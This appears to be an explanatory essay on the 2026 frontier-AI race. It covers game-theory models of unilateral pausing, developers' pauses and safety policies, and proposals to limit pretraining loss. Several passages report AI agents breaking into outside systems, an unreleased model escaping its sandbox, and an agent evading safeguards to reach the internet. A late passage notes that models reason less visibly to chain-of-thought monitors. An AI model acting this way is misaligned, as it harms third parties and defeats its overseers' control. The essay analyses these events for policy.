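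Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which you would lose 100. If you wait, your expected loss is 30. If you launch an equally dangerous system first, your expected loss is still 30, but you may also win the prize. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected loss would be 300 either way, so its size doesn't affect your decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers launch even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize so that they lose less by coming second.

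These results seem to conflict because Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, while Tan considers a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to go ahead. Both assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger created by the first, so they agree that fear of a catastrophe will not make a country stop while its rival races.

That assumption makes stopping alone pointless, however terrible the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. The essay's author told a commenter that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might be the best choice whatever the rival did.

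### When rivals can watch and respond

Companies can change their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or slowing down can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, permanent racing by both is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader's slowdown reduces it immediately, and the reduction lasts until the follower catches up. In one example with moderate danger, a leader that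 slowed down while its rival kept racing gave up only about 1.5 percent of the value it expected from racing.

This is some of the best theoretical support for stopping alone, but it applies only to a leader. A follower that stops doesn't change how advanced the leading system is. And if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, even the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

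Fudenberg and Koh also cast doubt on the older finding that ignorance is safer. In their model, firms find it harder to sustain a slowdown if they can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot punish cheating. AI developers train new models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond is more realistic for now, though a final sprint to superintelligence might leave no time to do so.

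A pause by the leading country can also tempt the one behind to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and examines when each of two countries would pause. In one of its four scenarios, "subversion", the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard, which fears it less, races to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level.

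People in an actual contest may not weigh the odds as carefully as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants competed in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

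Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups took risks about equally often. The opponent mattered more, as players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after the effects they had planned to test failed to appear, so the patterns need confirming. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. But if developers behave similarly, seeing a rival slow down might influence them more than another estimate of the danger would.

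### What one developer changes by leaving

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the choice facing one of three equal developers. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research to make its models more capable. If all three race, each devotes half its computing power to capabilities, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in every field. Gan assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

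| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75 percent |
| One almost stops capability research and the others respond | 57 percent |
| A common rule slows all three | 6 percent |

One developer's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Most of that reduction, which would be enormous if it were real, follows from Gan's assumption that each developer is responsible for its own third of the danger. Removing one third lowers the risk to about 61 percent even if the other two developers carry on as before. They do slow down a little, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50 to 35 percent, and this accounts for the last four points.

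A developer that held back alone would still be worse off under Gan's formula, which bases a developer's expected payoff on its chance of surviving, its chance of winning a commercial prize and how soon it finishes. Its chance of surviving would rise from 25 to 43 percent, but its expected payoff would be about a fifth lower than if it raced. If all developers followed a common rule, each one's expected payoff would be more than three times as large as in a race. But a developer that secretly broke the rule and raced would do about 40 percent better still, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold.

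Competition for the prize causes most of the risk in Gan's model. If the developers still chose their speeds separately but a lottery decided who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent. Competition has this effect even though being ahead doesn't guarantee winning. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has only a 55 percent chance. The prize matters less if the danger is smaller. When Gan set the risk from racing at a lower level, 25 percent, a common rule reduced it to about 4 percent, and the lottery alone achieved only about two-thirds of that reduction.

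The developers in Gan's model are identical, so it cannot show what happens when the most careful one leaves the race. The next table uses simpler, invented figures. Three developers are equally likely to finish first, and a typical one has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with its system. A joint slowdown cuts that chance to 5 percent for each developer.

| Assumption | Risk if one developer stays | Risk if it leaves | Risk if all slow down |
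|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters, and all three are equally careful | 30 percent | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| Only the first system matters, and the one considering leaving has a risk of 10 percent | 23 percent | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| As above, but its exit leads the other two to cut their risk to 20 percent | 23 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| Every system adds a separate 30 percent risk | 66 percent | 51 percent | 14 percent |

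In the first row, leaving achieves nothing because an equally dangerous company wins instead. In the second it does harm, which is roughly what Amodei and Alexander fear would happen if the careful companies left. Leaving would help if it led the remaining two companies to cut their risk from 30 percent to below about 23 percent, perhaps because a government intervened or because they no longer had a strong competitor close behind. If they hired the departing company's engineers and went faster, leaving would do even more harm than in the second row.

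The post *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that policymakers might act if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down and announced that nobody knew how to make its product safe. The idea is plausible, and Coxon's resignation showed how much attention even one employee can attract, but no company has tried it.

The last row explains why people who agree about the danger can disagree about leaving the race. If any advanced system can cause a catastrophe, each developer that stops removes some of the risk, even if it was the most careful of the three. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, all that matters is who builds it and how carefully. Today's accidents better fit the view that any advanced system can cause a catastrophe. OpenAI did not have to be ahead of its rivals for its agents to break into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's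 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also names a second company they broke into, Modal Labs.

### When the winner would suffer too

The American government rescued Citigroup, and many of the bank's rivals survived the crisis. An AI catastrophe of the kind these models describe would harm the company that caused it, its competitors and everyone else, and might leave no government to rescue them.

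The shared danger makes a joint halt more attractive than it was for the banks, because no developer can expect to escape a disaster it causes. But it also removes the reward for holding back alone. JPMorgan's caution about mortgage securities paid off because the bank was still in business when its rivals got into trouble. A careful AI developer could not escape a catastrophe in the same way, so the shared danger gives it a reason to stop alone only if stopping makes the catastrophe less likely.

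Developers also have too little reason to be careful, even if they expect an accident to harm them too. A chief executive who believes that a mistake would kill everyone may consider his own death and the loss of his company, but competition gives him no reason to consider the deaths of eight billion other people. Smaller accidents are more like the banking crisis, since much of the harm falls on outsiders while the developer stays in business. Liability could make the developer pay for that harm. After a catastrophe, there might be no court left to enforce liability, though Tan argues that the threat of it could still deter a launch.

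All of this works only if decision-makers believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, whatever the true harm. Citigroup's losses fell largely on its own shareholders, but that did not restrain bankers who thought the securities were safe.

Leading AI developers have less excuse for being surprised by the risks. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But believing in the risks may not be enough to make rivals stop either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

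Disagreement about the odds can prevent a halt even when everyone agrees on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose it would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, so that a government would stop if its rival did only when it put the chance of catastrophe above 1 percent. A government that puts the chance at 10 percent would then be willing to stop. A rival that puts it at 0.1 percent would keep building, and the first government, knowing this, would probably build too. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little unless the other is also convinced and each knows that the other is.

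## What AI developers have done when safety and competition conflicted

An AI developer that wants its rivals to slow down has to convince them that it takes the danger seriously. They have good reason to discount what it says, because nearly every company says it cares about safety. Rivals can learn more when a developer gives up a profitable product even though nothing has gone wrong, because fewer companies will do that.

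How much outsiders learn depends on how often an insincere company would do the same. Suppose they start out thinking a developer is as likely to be sincere as not. The first two columns of percentages are invented, and the third is calculated from them.

| What the developer does | Chance a sincere company would do it | Chance an insincere company would do it | Chance this developer is sincere |
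|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for slower development | 95 percent | 80 percent | 54 percent |
| Stops work after an accident | 90 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Gives up a profitable product unprompted | 50 percent | 10 percent | 83 percent |

Stopping after an accident can be expensive, but even a factory owner who cares only about profit will shut down a machine that has caught fire.

### Restraint before ChatGPT

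In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to produce spam and fake news, then released increasingly large versions, ending with the full one in November. Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, but techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits OpenAI's policy team with the decision to withhold it. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, argued for the decision in public.

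OpenAI lost little through this restraint because it had no product to sell at the time. The restraint also delayed others' access to a model of that size by only a few months, since two recent graduates had built their own by August.

Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2022 Anthropic delayed the first version of its Claude model by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Claude came out in March 2023. Anthropic might have won many of those users if it had gone first, but hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become so popular, so the company probably did not know how much it was giving up.

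Google had built chatbots but kept them from the public, partly to protect its reputation. It also had a commercial reason for caution, since people who get answers from a chatbot may make fewer of the searches that carry its advertisements. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would show it could dance, and that "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google opened Bard to the public in March.

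Nadella boasted that Microsoft had made a more cautious rival dance, the same image Prince had used to explain why his bank could not stop. Nadella was describing a deliberate strategy, so Microsoft could hardly have claimed that competition left it no choice.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. The policy allowed the company to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

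The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, added a wider exception. According to a footnote, if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

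OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

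These clauses make some sense for misuse, because OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help with a cyberattack if a criminal can already get that help from a rival's unguarded model. They make much less sense for accidents. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into somebody's computers, and each careless developer adds more systems that might do so.

The clauses could also lower everyone's standards. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards of 4. If each of the three may loosen its rules as long as it stays above the newcomer, all three can drop to 5. The least careful company would then set the standard for the rest, which Anthropic's race to the top is supposed to prevent.

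In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The third version of its policy made the selection argument, that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to "delay AI development and deployment" while it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise resembles Alexander's Plan C and has the same weakness. It would commit Anthropic to very little if the company's lead were as short as CA23 forecasts.

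Anthropic made the change openly, and a company that admits it will not stop alone misleads people less than one that promises to stop and then carries on. But the revision also shows that a voluntary pledge gives rivals little assurance. Anthropic was able to rewrite the rule before following it required a major sacrifice, and its stated reason, that others were moving ahead, was just as foreseeable in 2023.

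### What developers have given up

Two months after that revision, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public sale and limited access to around forty companies. It said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser. According to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement, using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems.

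No accident or law had forced Anthropic to limit the model to forty companies, and it gave up the sales it could have made to everyone else. The restriction also had commercial advantages, because telling the world that a model is too powerful to sell is good publicity, and the forty companies were the sort of customers Anthropic wanted. It is still one of the better examples of a developer giving up revenue for the sake of caution.

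Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice in October. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Few paying customers need a model that can attack computers, and K3.1 Pro was still good at it. But the decision counts against the idea that only American developers will accept a worse result for safety.

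OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, both times after something went wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

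In September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model evaded its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described one of the incidents behind the halt, in which an agent on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and used public chatbots, exposing users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

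OpenAI says the September halt hurt its competitive position, and it probably did. But the company would have needed to repair its controls even if it cared only about its customers and its legal bills. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in the same month the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for its new GPT-6 Astra model was so high. Chips that aren't training a new model may be available to serve paying customers, which would make a pause less expensive than it looks.

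Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Turning down public investors' money, even for a year, is a large sacrifice for a developer in an expensive race. But a private company can also keep its accounts to itself, and OpenAI could still sell shares later. Altman's explanation may be true, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the safety work influenced the decision.

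### Nine hours in September

Altman raised the idea of a joint slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff at a recent meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals. Amodei wrote the essay partly in response to attacks that summer by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems.

In Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, was the first of the others to reply, writing "Dario is right" an hour later. This surprised people in the industry, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier joint appeals. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed working through.

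In his statement, Amodei committed Anthropic to using outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman's statement came on the day his decision about the share sale became public. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without saying what their own companies would stop doing, which requires almost no sacrifice from a chief executive. All four also had a reason unrelated to their beliefs to back a gentler slowdown, since it might have helped their companies avoid harsher restrictions. When they spoke, congressional elections were 51 days away, many politicians wanted to act against AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal.

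Even so, the statements gave the companies some assurance about one another, because Musk's preference in particular had been unclear before that Saturday. A company that has publicly called for slower development will also find it harder to lobby against a law requiring slower development.

### What the companies did by December

All four companies kept building. The table lists their main models in early December and what each had done about money and speed.

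| Company | Main models | Money | Steps of its own to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | $81 billion share sale | Training delay and a waiting period |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Share sale put off | Training halt in September |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | Belongs to Alphabet | None attached to its endorsement |
| xAI | Grok 4.8, unreleased on 10 November | Belongs to SpaceX | None attached to its endorsement |

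OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on about 6 November and rated its cybersecurity capability "critical", according to a headline on the Chinese business site that published 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. Two months after agreeing with Amodei, Musk predicted that his next model, Grok 5, would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported.

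Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the sale was the largest initial public offering on record. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day, including Coxon, who had resigned in September.

Strictly speaking, none of this contradicts what the companies had said, because pacing, as Amodei defined it, did not mean halting progress. A promise that loose is hard to break, so it is also hard to tell whether a company is keeping it. Measuring a developer's speed would make that easier to judge.

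### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already begun measuring how fast Anthropic was developing AI when Amodei published his September essay. For 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, its researchers examined the company's computing power, staffing, employee surveys and data on the performance of released and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

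METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary of the evidence in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It may not apply to messier work with no clear right answer. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

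METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build their successors without people taking part in the work or understanding it.

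Newspapers contrasted the finding with Amodei's call to slow down, which was slightly unfair, because faster progress was one of his two reasons for the call and most of the data came from before Anthropic had changed anything. The assessment is better evidence of how much the company would have to slow down. At twice its old pace, a company that stopped all research for six weeks a year would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in the other 46. The same stop would bring the year's progress back to about its old level only if the pace were near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.1 times the old one.

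METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had thought that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and overly broad questions.

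Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting back an outside group that had criticised it, though it is hard to tell how much this helped the company and how much it hurt. The new findings came out two weeks before its share sale, and a report that its models were improving twice as fast may have alarmed the public but pleased investors.

### What Anthropic did on its own

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for its rivals. The best known is a six-week delay in training its next model, which moved the start of pretraining from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks "very substantial"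 when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some models because its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes both statements but does not distinguish them from the delay in pretraining. By then the company had evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

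Dozens of engineers and researchers at Anthropic had moved indefinitely to alignment, security and related work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders from the teams that build the models. With the extra staff, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

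Some of these measures would make sense even for a company with no interest in safety. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable property, and a rival that stole them would save years of work. Moving senior people out of model-building is harder to explain commercially. Keeping a new model from employees is also harder to explain commercially if METR is right that help from AI accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration.

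After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. In an essay, Amodei suggested that the law should require all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of each wait if it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
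|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain, but by his estimates the 14-day wait still gains more time than the six-week delay in pretraining, which gains only days. The wait keeps each new model out of the research that produces the next one, while the pretraining delay happens once and lets research continue.

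The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the difference between what Amodei recommends and what he will do alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer control AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, and only if research stopped during each wait. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do.

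Amodei's position fits his view that a company that falls far behind loses its influence, but that view doesn't explain why 14 days was the right number. Anthropic could have waited 60 days after one model and gone back to 14 if no rival did the same, in the way Irving proposes for a conditional pause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure, though Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

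Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, after falling below their issue price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept expensive safety measures, since they may have judged that these steps would cost little. But if Anthropic's managers had expected the share price to collapse, as Prince expected his bankers to quit, they now have some reason to think they could go further.

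OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be adjusted as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control over their own future. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) noted that they gave few details and did not mention a role for government. Altman and Brockman did make the same argument as Prince, saying that shared standards were needed so that cautious companies would not lose out.

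### What outsiders cannot see

People outside a company usually can't see when it had planned to start training a model. A developer that had always meant to begin in January could announce in November that it was delaying training by six weeks, and outsiders would be unable to tell that nothing had changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised this possibility, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and be moving to the next stage as usual. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward.

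There is no evidence that the delay is false, and it would be odd to transfer staff just for show. How much the delay hurt Anthropic is still uncertain, partly because that depends on its rivals' troubles. A third reader said OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing ground to its closest competitor, although it would still lose some to Google, xAI and the Chinese developers.

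METR's researchers saw far more than the public, but their work ended in late October, before the delay began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

That may well be a good reason, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But it also means that rivals can't see some of the evidence they would need before they could trust one another to slow down. METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

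In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing. OpenAI has also released internal data on its models' progress, but nobody else can check the data because it comes from a private collection of code.

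## Can limits on all AI developers be agreed and checked?

The naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 because they knew whose ships mattered and could count them. An agreement to slow AI would need the right parties, a quantity to limit, a way to check that quantity, a penalty for violations, and laws that let competitors make such a deal. By December 2026, American developers had some of these in place, but no limit.

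### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that every developer of frontier models should have four layers of control:

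1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

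Citigroup had risk managers, auditors and a board too, and they did not prevent its losses. The accord's layers could still catch accidents, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, an idea Karpf had questioned 12 days earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. The companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

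The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings may prove more useful than the four layers, because the main American developers could use them to discuss a limit. However, no Chinese developer signed.

### Why counting computing power is not enough

Computing power once looked like the obvious thing to limit. Training a large model took huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Regulators could track both, and using more of them predictably produced a better model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described how heavily regulation depended on this assumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

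But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Better methods had made up the difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

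Another option is to limit the total computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work should count toward such a limit. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the limit. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but the company then couldn't use its spare chips for safety research.

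### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a 40 percent chance has a loss of about 0.92. At 50 percent the loss falls to 0.69, so lower is better. Perplexity, the term in the title of Pachocki's post, expresses the same quantity another way.

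OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explained. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732 in November. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Another improvement as large as the last would lower the loss to about 0.70, the top of that range.

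He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. No developer would cross the limit until researchers reached the milestone, and developers would then set the next limit. His example milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

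Loss is useful because it sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models have mastered the usual tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

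Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later. This is a small example of what Osgood recommended, a modest concession that invites a rival to respond.

### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's figures came with an argument against the proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

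His first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
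| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

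The second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It might change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a task other than predicting the next token. Customers wouldn't mind a higher loss if the finished product worked just as well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary changes in method.

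Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a model can learn bad behaviour if even one of them rewards the wrong thing. He compared four recent Claude models that had similar later training. The one with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the one with the strongest scored 2.67 (lower is better).

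This evidence is weak, as Kaplan admitted. It comes from four models made by one company, and the best-behaved of them was also the most aware that it was being tested. Monitoring could also become harder. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan expects monitors to improve along with the models, but nobody has shown that they will keep up.

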